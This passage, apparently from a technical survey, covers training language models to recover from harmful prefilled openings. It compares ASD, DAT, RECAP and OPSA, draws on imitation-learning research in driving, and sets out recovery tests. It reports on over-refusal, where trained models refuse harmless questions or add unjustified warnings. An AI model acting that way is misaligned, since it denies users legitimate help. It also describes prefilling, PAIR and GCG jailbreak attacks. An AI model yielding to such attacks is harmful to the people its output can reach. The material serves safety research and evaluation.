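Here the student sees the attacked request and the teacher sees the plain one. K(w) is the sum of the divergences at all positions after w, averaged over the student's possible continuations. By the chain rule for KL divergence, this equals the divergence between the student's and the teacher's complete continuations. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the student and teacher give to any event, including ending in refusal, differ by at most √(K(w)/2). Because the average is over the student's own continuations, K(w) can be estimated from answers sampled from the student, which is the theoretical reason for training on-policy.

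If the teacher recovers 95% of the time and K is 0.02, the student recovers at least 85% of the time. At K = 2, the bound allows a difference of 100 percentage points, so it rules out no recovery rate for the student. Over a continuation of 256 tokens, K stays below 2 only if the average divergence per token is below about 0.008.

Even a tight bound helps only if the teacher recovers. If the teacher recovers 10% of the time, a student that matches it perfectly will too. This is a real weakness, because many models continue a harmful prefix even when the request is plain. In the experiments, however, the student recovered more often than its first teacher, which the bound doesn't predict. This may be because the teacher improved each round.

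A low training loss also doesn't establish that K is small because the loss, unlike K, averages over positions instead of summing them, leaves out answers that the judge labels harmless, and can miss differences among the tokens it groups together.

### One refusal or many

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), a 2026 method by Hu and colleagues, by contrast trains on an especially wide range of attacked requests but uses a fixed refusal as the target and penalises a harmful reference answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested DAT and ASD on 100 harmful requests that were not used to train ASD. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B.

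| Attack | Original | DAT | ASD | DAT, then ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 91 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 92 | 35 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 small random changes | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain request, 1,000 tries | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,024 versions from a diffusion language model | 98 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Any of these | 100 | 44 | 14 | 1 |

Most of the difference between 44% and 14% comes from PAIR. Hu and colleagues had measured 18% for the same DAT model, with no successes for PAIR. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' version of PAIR is stronger against every model they tested, so it may have exposed a weakness that the earlier test missed. Judging from the table, the total without PAIR would be between 11% and 19% for DAT and 11% or 12% for ASD. On Llama-3-8B, the totals including PAIR were 47% for DAT and 8% for ASD, but ASD did worse when the attacker just repeated the plain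 request, at 5% compared with 0% for DAT. Each ASD result comes from a single training run.

The DAT model's refusals were far less varied than the ASD model's. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to the plain harmful requests from each Qwen model. The DAT model gave only 268 different answers, and a single refusal made up 99.66% of the total. The ASD model gave 99,981 different answers, about as many as the original model.

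They also measured how training changed the probability of prewritten refusals and harmful answers. DAT made the refusal that Qwen usually gave after DAT training more likely, but it made other refusals drastically less likely, along with harmful answers. ASD made all the refusals somewhat more likely and harmful answers less likely. This means ASD had made Qwen more inclined to refuse in general, whereas DAT had taught it one particular refusal.

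A single refusal sentence is a poor correction when the answer has already started with something else. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prefilled the Qwen models with the first few tokens of 59 compliant answers. With no prefix, both the DAT and ASD models almost always refused. After eight prefilled tokens, the DAT model no longer refused directly. It sometimes complied, but more often it stopped short or kept repeating the same token. The ASD model still refused in a substantial share of cases, though the gap between the two models narrowed with longer prefixes. It could also fit a refusal to the words before it. When the prefix began to describe a fake charity, the model completed the sentence by calling the scheme illegal and then declined to help.

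The same advantage did not appear with Llama-3-8B. After eight prefilled tokens, the DAT and ASD versions both complied 9% of the time, and the DAT version explicitly refused more often (16% vs. 6%). The evidence that matching a teacher leads to better recovery from a prefilled opening than DAT therefore comes from one model.

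## Keeping the model from learning the wrong lesson

A model trained on examples that contain a deviation and its correction may also learn to produce the deviation, to rely on some accidental mark that the deviation left in its input, or to correct answers that had nothing wrong with them. Each of these problems needs its own check, because a test that only starts from harmful openings can miss all three.

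### Copying the deviation

In text, the deviation is part of the token sequence the model is learning to write. A safety-trained model gives the first words of a harmful answer a very low probability, and the usual loss pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. If the loss covered those words, each example would teach the model to start complying and then to stop.

Suppose such training raised the recovery probability from 0 to 90% but also raised the chance of a harmful opening from 0.1% to 20%. By the earlier formula a × (1 − r), harmful answers to plain requests would rise from 0.1% to 2%, yet a prefilling test would still show a large improvement. The sign of copying is therefore an increase in harmful openings without prefilling.

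The remedy is to leave the injected tokens out of the loss, as Qi and colleagues did. It also helps to limit how much the altered examples count, because a model trained only on answers with a bad start would never be trained to start well. ChauffeurNet limited its altered examples to a tenth of the normal weight.

### When more information makes driving worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks trained on the same drives. One network's input shows only the road, while the other's also shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both fit the recordings well, but the network with the dashboard view learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off because nothing has pressed the brake, so it doesn't brake.

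This is *causal confusion*, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Ordinary cloning learns p(a | x), the action a that usually accompanies the situation x in the recordings. A robust policy has to learn what causal inference writes as p(a | do(x)), the expert's action when someone sets x from outside. If someone switched on the brake light by hand, a human driver would keep driving, but the first network would brake.

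The dashboard is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. The networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly with or without this addition, but those that had it needed far more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the game score.

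They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game:

| | With the car's past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on expert data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The shortcut remained even though the training data already included perturbations of the expert's driving. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

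*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general sign of this problem as low open-loop loss with poor closed-loop performance. The misleading cue is often the policy's own previous action, as with the car at the yellow light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*.

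To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with a random set of input features hidden in each example. They then let it act with different sets hidden and used its scores to estimate which features helped. The 30 features they extracted from Pong images can form about a billion sets, so they estimated a value for each feature instead of trying every set. On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right features. Hiding features at random without these trial runs, much as ChauffeurNet did with the car's past motion, helped less and improved performance on only one of the three video games.

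DAgger also worked on the control tasks, but it needed hundreds of expert labels on one and tens of thousands on the other. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid both expert labels and rewards by varying the task's starting state, although they tested this only on two simple control problems.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar fault in cloned networks driving in the CARLA simulator and names it the *inertia problem*. A car waiting at a red light is almost always still waiting a moment later, so the recordings link low speed with no acceleration. The cloned network stops too often and then has trouble starting again.

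With more training data, a larger share of trips failed because the car had not used the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. In most test conditions, 10 hours of driving data gave better results than 100. The extra hours added many more routine moments than unusual ones, which probably strengthened the shortcut.

The demonstrator's controls already contained noise, but this did not solve the problem. The reason may be that noise while driving provides examples of getting back on course, but few of a car that has stopped for no reason and needs to start moving again.

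Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image did help, making it rely less on the measured speed. In a new town with new weather, this raised the share of completed trips from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

### What a refusing model might react to

Recovery examples for refusal may contain a misleading cue like the brake light. The harmful opening usually comes from another model, so its style may differ from that of the model in training. In Lyu and colleagues' examples, where a harmful passage interrupts a refusal, there is also an awkward join where the passage begins. If ordinary training answers contain no text from other sources, the style or the join predicts refusal perfectly. The model could then learn to refuse after any awkward join, including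 one in a harmless answer that a user has partly written.

This is an inference from how developers build the examples, and none of the refusal studies described here tests it directly. The worry is reasonable because NVIDIA's networks did learn to steer by the distortions in warped images. But Qi and colleagues' training also weakened attacks that put no foreign text into the answer, so their model must have learned more than a reaction to joins.

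A developer could test for this by giving the model harmless requests, each with the start of a reply that another model wrote, cut off mid-sentence. If the model refuses more often than it does with smooth openings, it is probably reacting to the point where the other model's text breaks off. Training it to continue the same examples helpfully would break the link between awkward text and refusal.

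Further evidence that models react to particular words is also indirect. XSTest contains 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a computer process, that resemble unsafe ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave these to Qwen2.5-14B before training and after training with either DAT, which uses a fixed refusal, or ASD, their method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that sees the plain request. The table shows refusal rates for six of the ten kinds of question, each with 25 examples.

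| Safe questions about | Original | DAT | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Harmless targets | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Public information about people | 8% | 8% | 16% |

The errors included harmless uses of "kill". Akhondzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of sensitivity to surface cues, but say it doesn't show what the model learned. A model that had become more cautious about anything near a dangerous subject would produce a similar table. Asking the same question twice, once with "kill" and once with "stop", would help distinguish the two explanations.

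### Refusing too much

Over-correction occurs in driving too. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. One crashed into other vehicles less often than the other but ran out of time more often, because it tended to stop even where there was no danger. It would score better on a test that counted only crashes, just as a model that refuses everything would score well on a test with only harmful requests.

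ASD made both of its main models much harder to attack and much less helpful. In the table, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeded on it, and the other columns show how many XSTest questions the model answered.

| Training round | Qwen: requests broken | Qwen: safe questions answered | Llama: requests broken | Llama: safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
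| 1 | 90% | 70.0% | 93% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 22% | 25.6% | 34% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 14% | 31.2% | 23% | 56.8% |
| 7 | – | – | 8% | 44.0% |

Over the same five rounds, Qwen lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the damage. XSTest exaggerates how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, since its questions are designed to invite mistaken refusals, but a fall from 84% to 31% is too large to dismiss. By comparison, Qwen3-8B lost only about two points on XSTest when trained with Self-ReSET, which rewards helpful answers to harmless requests.

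The final Qwen model refused indirectly in 169 answers and flatly in only one. In one case, the model called it inappropriate to end a Python process and then gave the commands for doing so. In such a case, the user still gets the answer, but with an unjustified warning.

Both models had a benign anchor throughout, and without one the result would probably have been far worse. In a separate test, Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for one round with and without the anchor. The model answered 75.6% of the XSTest questions with the anchor and none without it. For supervised training on written refusals, the figures were 40.4% and 1.2%.

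Attacks succeeded on only 1% of harmful requests against the model that answered no safe questions, compared with 98% against the anchored model. One round of anchored training therefore gave very little protection, so the comparison doesn't show how much helpfulness an anchor preserves at a given level of safety. The anchor also can't prevent over-refusal indefinitely. After three rounds of supervised training with an anchor, attacks succeeded on only 2% of requests, but the model answered just 3.6% of safe questions.

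A likely reason for the gradual decline under ASD is that each round starts with a new teacher. The anchor keeps the student close to the model from the start of that round. If the model learns to refuse a harmless question in the first round, the anchor in the second round tends to preserve that refusal. Anchoring every round to the original model might prevent this, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues report no such test.

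The choice of anchor requests may also matter. Qwen's anchor used ordinary chat, where words like "kill" are rare. In the main Llama run, half of the anchor requests were safe but resembled harmful ones, and Llama kept more of its helpfulness. The two runs also differed in model, learning rate and teacher instructions, so the anchor may not explain the difference. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest testing helpfulness on harmless requests that use dangerous-sounding words, and keeping the test questions out of training.

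### RECAP: flawed reasoning in both directions

Excessive caution is also a deviation, so developers can inject it and train the model to recover from it. RECAP, a method from Meta, does this alongside ordinary recovery training. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies RECAP to models that reason in writing before they answer.

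They first showed that such models tend to adopt whatever attitude their reasoning starts with. When they gave four DeepSeek models the first 200 words of a weaker model's reasoning about harmful requests, the average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. Excessive caution also spread this way. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 97% of XSTest questions on its own, but 88% when continuing the reasoning of a more cautious Qwen model.

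The training set contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. A weakly aligned 7-billion-parameter model wrote unsafe reasoning for the harmful requests, and a version of the same model tuned to refuse wrote over-cautious reasoning for the harmless ones. Peng and colleagues used this reasoning as prefixes in some of the examples but added none to the mathematics problems.

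From each starting point, the model writes 16 continuations. One judge scores safety, another scores whether the model helped with a harmless request, and a program checks the mathematics. Continuing in the direction of the prefix earns a low score in both cases. Training then maximises

average over t > ℓ of min(ρₜ · A, clip(ρₜ, 0.8, 1.28) · A)

where ℓ is the length of the prefix and A is the advantage, calculated from the 16 scores as in Self-ReSET. The ratio ρₜ compares the current probability of token t with its probability when the model wrote it, and the clipping limits how far the model can move in one update.

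The condition t > ℓ excludes the prefix from training. All 16 attempts share the same prefix and their advantages add up to zero, so their pushes on it would largely cancel even without this condition. In supervised training, every example pushes in the same direction, so the pushes don't cancel and leaving out the prefix matters more.

The table compares RECAP with reward training that uses the same requests but no prefixes. Each score is the percentage of safe answers, helpful answers or correct solutions, averaged over three runs.

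| Test | Llama-8B: original | Llama-8B: reward only | Llama-8B: RECAP | Qwen-14B: original | Qwen-14B: reward only | Qwen-14B: RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same with unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
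| Safe questions (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The gain on disguised requests is good evidence that the models learned more than a reaction to text they didn't write, because that test involves no prefilling. The end of a prefix is also a poor signal for refusal, since the model should refuse after some prefixes and help after others. A model could still learn to contradict whatever its reasoning says first. The examples without prefixes discourage this, but a direct test would prefill safe reasoning for a harmful request and check whether the model contradicts it.

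Reward training without prefixes made Llama refuse more safe questions, but RECAP did not. On Qwen, training without prefixes did not cause this problem. Part of the problem on Llama came from the reward, which increased with the safety judge's confidence. When the safety reward was pass-or-fail instead, Llama trained without prefixes answered 89.2% of safe questions, up from 78.0%. RECAP reached 95.2% with the pass-or-fail reward, but its score on disguised requests fell from 88.8% to 82.2%.

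### How many prefixes, and how long

Peng and colleagues varied the prefixes in further runs on Llama-8B but used them only on harmful requests, so we can learn nothing from these runs about the right amount of over-cautious reasoning.

As the share of harmful requests paired with a prefix of unsafe reasoning rose from 25% to 100%, safety first improved and then declined. At 100%, the model had no practice in starting safely by itself. Larger shares also made it less helpful on safe questions. Peng and colleagues settled on 50%, as Qi and colleagues had.

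They tried prefixes of 100 to 700 words. Up to 500 words, longer prefixes generally improved safety without reducing helpfulness, but at 700 words both got worse. Every length gave better safety than training without prefixes. A developer who wants a model to recover from very long harmful openings may therefore have to accept some loss of safety and helpfulness elsewhere, though results from one model are too little evidence to set the limit at 500 words.

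The direction of the prefix mattered most. Replacing unsafe reasoning with safe reasoning on harmful requests left the model less safe than using no prefixes at all. The model could earn a high reward by continuing the safe reasoning, so it learned little about correcting itself. This supports the basic idea of perturbation training. The best test of RECAP's two-sided design would compare unsafe prefixes with and without over-cautious ones on otherwise identical data, but these runs don't include that comparison.

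A model might also recover once and then give in when the harmful reasoning returns. To test this, Peng and colleagues let the model answer, told it to start again, and put the same flawed reasoning back, for up to three rounds.

| Round | Safe answers, reward only | Safe answers, RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 69.7% | 97.4% |

On the 313 test requests, RECAP's failures rose from 4 to 8, while those of the model trained without prefixes rose from 65 to 95. RECAP's recovery therefore persisted against this attack. But the attack reused essentially the same text each time, and a determined attacker would change the text after seeing how the model recovered.

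### Keeping other abilities

Safety training can also damage skills unrelated to refusal. Two methods from May 2026 suggest that this happens less when the model trains on its own answers than when it copies fixed ones.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same setup as ASD, except that the teacher stays fixed at the original model. It compares this with supervised training on answers the teacher wrote in advance.

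Supervised and on-policy training differed most in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b after training against disguised harmful requests. Supervised training reduced its accuracy to below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while on-policy training preserved much of it. Guessing on the four-choice science test would score about 25%, so a score below 10% means the model mostly failed to give a usable answer. Over-refusal is a likely cause, since Han and colleagues also report much more of it in this model.

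Supervised training to stop the same model from agreeing with users' mistakes lowered its scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 percentage points, while on-policy training lowered them by at most about 7. In many other combinations of model and task, the two methods' results were too close to tell apart.

The model trained on-policy held off about 99% of attacks from an attacker that learned from each model's answers. The size of its advantage over the supervised model is unclear, because the paper gives the supervised model's average defence rate as 87% in the abstract and about 95% in the results.

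*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPSA, which gives the student and the teacher the same request but adds an instruction for the teacher. The instruction encourages refusal if the request is harmful and help if it is harmless. Like RECAP, OPSA therefore corrects both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, but it does so without injecting flawed reasoning.

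The teacher has to be safer than the student for this to work. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the original model into a safe one. In a test of three instructions on three models, a higher rate always led to a safer student. Measuring this rate before training takes little compute.

The table compares OPSA with ThinkSafe, which uses supervised training on refusals the model wrote itself. Both methods used the same set of requests. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA.

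| Model | Reasoning and coding score | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52 / 44 / 48 | 66 / 19 / 15 | 2 / 15 / 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71 / 68 / 72 | 49 / 14 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 / 83 / 87 | 27 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 8 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | 61 / 58 / 61 | 73 / 42 / 32 | 1 / 14 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 73 / 71 / 72 | 55 / 10 / 9 | 0 / 8 / 4 |

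On average, ThinkSafe lowered the models' reasoning and coding scores by about 3.5 points, while OPSA lowered them by less than half a point. Both methods made every model refuse more harmless requests. The increase was usually smaller with OPSA, but Qwen3-1.7B refused more than twice as many harmless requests after OPSA as after ThinkSafe. Fu and colleagues' combined safety score still rose for that model, because the score averages harmfulness and over-refusal, and the fall in harmful answers outweighed the extra refusals.

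OPSA also reduced the success of prefilling attacks on all five models, to zero on two of them, although its training contained no prefilled answers. The models often gave harmful answers before training, so their own answers probably included enough bad openings for them to learn from. OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR's reworded requests on three of the five models.

OPSA's models refused no more than about 5% of XSTest questions, but this doesn't show that OPSA avoids ASD's over-refusal, because the two projects used different models and different judges. The measured refusal rate depends heavily on how the judge defines a refusal. If Akhondzadeh and colleagues had counted only flat refusals, the rate for their final Qwen model would have been 1 question in 250.

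## Measuring recovery

After training a model to recover, a developer still has to test whether it does. Open-loop scores can mislead, as ChauffeurNet's reversed ranking showed, and a test of plain harmful requests reveals little about recovery. Driving researchers have measured how misleading open-loop tests are, and one of their remedies suits language models well: starting the test with the car already off course.

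### Low error, bad driving

To find out how well open-loop tests predict driving, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks that differed in training data, size and loss function. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in the CARLA simulator. Among the half of the networks with the smallest errors, the correlation between steering error and completed trips in a new town with new weather had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

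Changing the test recordings raised the correlation more than changing the error formula did. Adding noise to the driver's steering raised it to 0.54, and adding views from side cameras raised it to 0.77. The best of the other error formulas reached 0.65 on ordinary recordings. An open-loop test is therefore much more useful when it includes situations off the expert's path.

Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average. Average loss on a written refusal can hide a fault in the same way, because a hundred predictable words outweigh the single token where the model either stops or carries on.

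In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores can even move in opposite directions. They tested planners on nuPlan, the benchmark Cheng and colleagues also used. One planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance from the car ahead. All scores run from 0 to 100.

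| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars react | Closed-loop, other cars replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Open, a small network | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates several IDM plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid, the same with a learned long-range forecast | 84 | 92 | 93 |

The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's over eight seconds. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly and then drove off the road as its small errors added up.

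A planner's open-loop score can improve without the car driving any better. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so in PDM-Hybrid, Dauner and colleagues let a network adjust only the part after that. The open-loop score doubled, while the car drove exactly as before. Similarly, a language model could lower its loss on written refusals by predicting their closing sentences more accurately, without refusing any more often.

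### Starting the test off course

Closed-loop simulation avoids these problems but is slow, because the planner has to respond to each new situation in turn. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe a cheaper test, which they use in the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark:

1. The planner receives a real recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. A program scores the plan and works out where the car would end up.
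2. The planner then receives about a dozen artificial views of the scene four seconds later, from positions up to two metres to either side of the human driver's and at various distances along the road. It makes a new plan from each.
3. The program averages the scores of these new plans, giving most weight to starting positions close to where the first plan would have taken the car.

The final score is

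s = s₁ · Σᵢ wᵢ s₂,ᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

where s₁ is the score of the first plan, s₂,ᵢ the score from starting position xᵢ, x̂ the place where the first plan ends, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The weights add up to 1.

Across 83 planners, this score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best test without displaced starts. The score needed 13 plans per scene instead of 80. The improvement is useful but moderate. Cao and colleagues compared the score only with another simulator, not with real driving.

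A planner trained only on real images scored 62 on the real starting views and 61 on artificial copies of them, so the artificial images themselves barely lowered its score. From the displaced positions it scored 44, and most of that drop came from being off course. A refusal test needs a similar control, because inserting text into an answer may disturb a model even if the text is harmless.

Giving more weight to likely deviations makes sense for accidents, but attackers choose which weaknesses to exploit, so a test of resistance to attack should also report the unweighted average and the worst case.

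### Two models that an ordinary test can't separate

Suppose two models, A and B, each begin a harmful answer once in 1,000 harmful requests. A then recovers 5% of the time and B 95% of the time. In a test of 1,000 requests, the expected numbers of harmful answers are

A: 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.95

B: 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05

B scores higher on the test only about 60% of the time, usually by a single answer, which could easily be luck. The developer would need around 10,000 requests per model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

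Forcing both models to start from a harmful opening makes the difference obvious. In 100 trials of each, A should fail about 95 times and B about 5 times. With exactly those results, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates would be 89–98% for A and 2–11% for B. Even ten trials per model would nearly always be enough to tell them apart.

Forced entry measures recovery but not how often a model begins a harmful answer by itself. A hypothetical model C might recover only 5% of the time, like A, but begin a harmful answer once in 100,000 harmful requests. Without prefilling, it would give 9.5 harmful answers per million such requests, compared with 50 for B. C is the safer model on a service that blocks prefilling, if attackers can't raise its rate of harmful openings by other means, but B is far safer as a download. The developer should therefore report both the recovery rate and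 the rate of harmful openings.

### Building the test

A single recovery rate can hide most of the faults described in earlier sections. The table lists what a fuller test should include and which fault each part can detect.

| Part of the test | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|
| Harmful prefixes of very different lengths | Recovery only near the start of an answer |
| Harmful passages in the middle of a refusal or a harmless answer | Recovery only when the answer opens badly |
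| Prefixes from the model itself and from several others | Reaction to an unfamiliar style |
| Kinds of harm that training left out | Reliance on familiar subjects or phrases |
| Many sampled answers per prefix | Harmful answers that are possible but not the most likely |
| A score for harm written before the model stops | Refusals that come too late |
| Complete answers and further turns | Relapse after a refusal |
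| Harmless requests with similar prefixes | Refusal of anything that contains inserted text |
| Human checks of the automatic judge | Wrong scores |
| Confidence intervals | Differences that are only chance |

Prefix lengths of 5, 25, 100, 500 and 2,500 tokens are a sensible series, which reaches the deepest prefills in the Any-Depth Alignment tests. Some prefixes should break off mid-sentence. Five lengths, two positions and two sources give 20 conditions, and sampling 20 answers to each of 50 requests in each condition gives 20,000 answers. The developer should report each condition separately.

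A developer needs to sample several answers to each prefix because models with the same average recovery rate can behave very differently. Suppose two models recover 90% of the time on average. The first has a 90% chance of recovering from any prefix, while the second always recovers from nine prefixes in ten and never from the tenth. An attacker who picks one prefix at random and tries it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model, but only a 10% chance against the second. If the attacker can search for prefixes and finds one that the second model never recovers from, though, the attack will succeed every time.

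To measure harm before the refusal in a prefilling test, the judge should score only the text the model added, because the attacker already had the rest. A model that recovers 95% of the time but takes 300 tokens to stop may do more damage than one that recovers 80% of the time and stops immediately. The test should therefore record the final outcome, how many tokens the model writes before it stops, and how often those tokens contain a usable harmful detail.

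For the harmless controls, the developer can again use ordinary requests with partly written helpful answers, taken from the same sources and cut to the same lengths as the harmful prefixes. A second set should use harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest.

### Checking the judge

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) prefilled six tokens of a compliant answer and scored the results with two judges. One was a keyword rule that counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase, and the other was a language model fine-tuned for the task. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of requests, the attack success rate was 73.1% under the keyword rule and 22.9% under the model judge.

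The two judges also gave different results on whether one defence made things worse. When Xue and colleagues put examples of plain refusals in the prompt, the attack success rate rose to 88.8% by the keyword rule but stayed about the same, at 22.3%, by the model judge. Examples of answers that begin to comply and then turn to refusal worked much better by both measures, with attack success rates of 2.9% and 0.6%, but they also made most of the tested models refuse many more harmless requests.

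A keyword rule is particularly likely to misclassify answers that change direction. It counts a harmful answer as safe if the answer ends with an apology, and a safe answer as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase.

If the developer knows how often a judge is wrong, a simple formula corrects the average:

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

so p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the true share of harmful answers, s is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake. With s at 90% and f at 5%, model B's true failure rate of 5% would appear as 9.25%, and a model that never fails would appear to fail 5% of the time. People have to estimate s and f by reading a sample of answers from the same test, because a judge that is accurate on complete refusals may be less accurate on answers that switch to a refusal partway through.

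Confidence intervals also need care, because 20 answers to the same prefix are not 20 independent tests. Suppose a model answers each of 100 prefixes 20 times, and always recovers from half of the prefixes and never from the rest. The standard error of the 50% failure rate is 5 percentage points, because the test sampled only 100 prefixes. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would wrongly give about 1 point. Calculating the interval by repeatedly resampling whole prefixes, with all their answers, avoids this mistake. Even zero failures in 300 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

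### Relapse in later turns

A model can also refuse and then give in when the user tries again. RECAP's repeated resets tested for this with a fixed text. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 597 conversations kept from a two-hour challenge in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a model trained largely for Italian. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled every message as safe or unsafe.

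Recovery here means the first safe response after an unsafe one. It is *absolute* if all later responses are safe and *temporary* if a later one is unsafe. *Misalignment length* is the number of turns before the model recovers, and *recovery duration* is the number of turns it then stays safe. The table gives the results for two classifier sizes.

| | Llama Guard, 1 billion parameters | Llama Guard, 8 billion parameters |
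|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe response | 202 | 193 |
| Conversations with a recovery | 87 | 66 |
| Conversations with more than one recovery | 19 | 5 |
| Average misalignment length | 1.6 turns | 2.1 turns |
| Average recovery duration | 3.7 turns | 2.3 turns |
| Agreement with human labels | 77% | 70% |

In the same conversations, recovery looks clearly better when measured with the small classifier than with the large one. For hateful content, misalignment lasted 1.25 turns on average with the small classifier and 2.63 with the large one. The human labels apply to whole conversations and the classifier's to single messages, which probably explains some of the disagreement between them. Still, these figures are too uncertain to establish how well Minerva recovers.

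The method is more useful than the numbers, particularly because it separates two kinds of recovery. A model that refuses when the user repeats a harmful request has resisted, but one that gives a harmless reply to a harmless question may not have changed at all. A test of recovery should count only the first kind or report the two separately. It should also fix the number of turns in advance, because the students usually moved on once an attack had worked, which left the model fewer turns in which to recover.

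### Harmful reachability

Sampling is one way to look past a model's most likely answer. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, published in October, instead add up the probabilities of harmful continuations. Their *harmful reachability* is

H_L(x) = Σ p(y₁ … y_L | x)

where x is the request and the sum covers every continuation of L tokens that a judge labels harmful. If x also includes a harmful prefix, and L is long enough for the answer to finish, H_L is the chance of a harmful ending. That equals 1 minus the recovery probability if every answer ends either in harm or in refusal.

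The full sum is impossible to compute because the number of continuations grows exponentially with L. Kapoor and colleagues therefore build a small tree of likely continuations:

1. At each step, they keep the most likely tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two tokens.
2. They repeat this for eight tokens, which gives at most 256 continuations.
3. A language model judges each continuation.
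4. They multiply the token probabilities along each harmful path and add up the results.

The researchers tested four open models on 100 harmful requests. When a program always picked the most likely next token, none of the models gave a harmful answer. The tree showed large differences among the models, and so did a second test in which the researchers disguised the requests in 18 known ways.

| Model | Harmful probability, plain requests | Highest harmful probability, 18 disguises | Requests for which any disguise worked |
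|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
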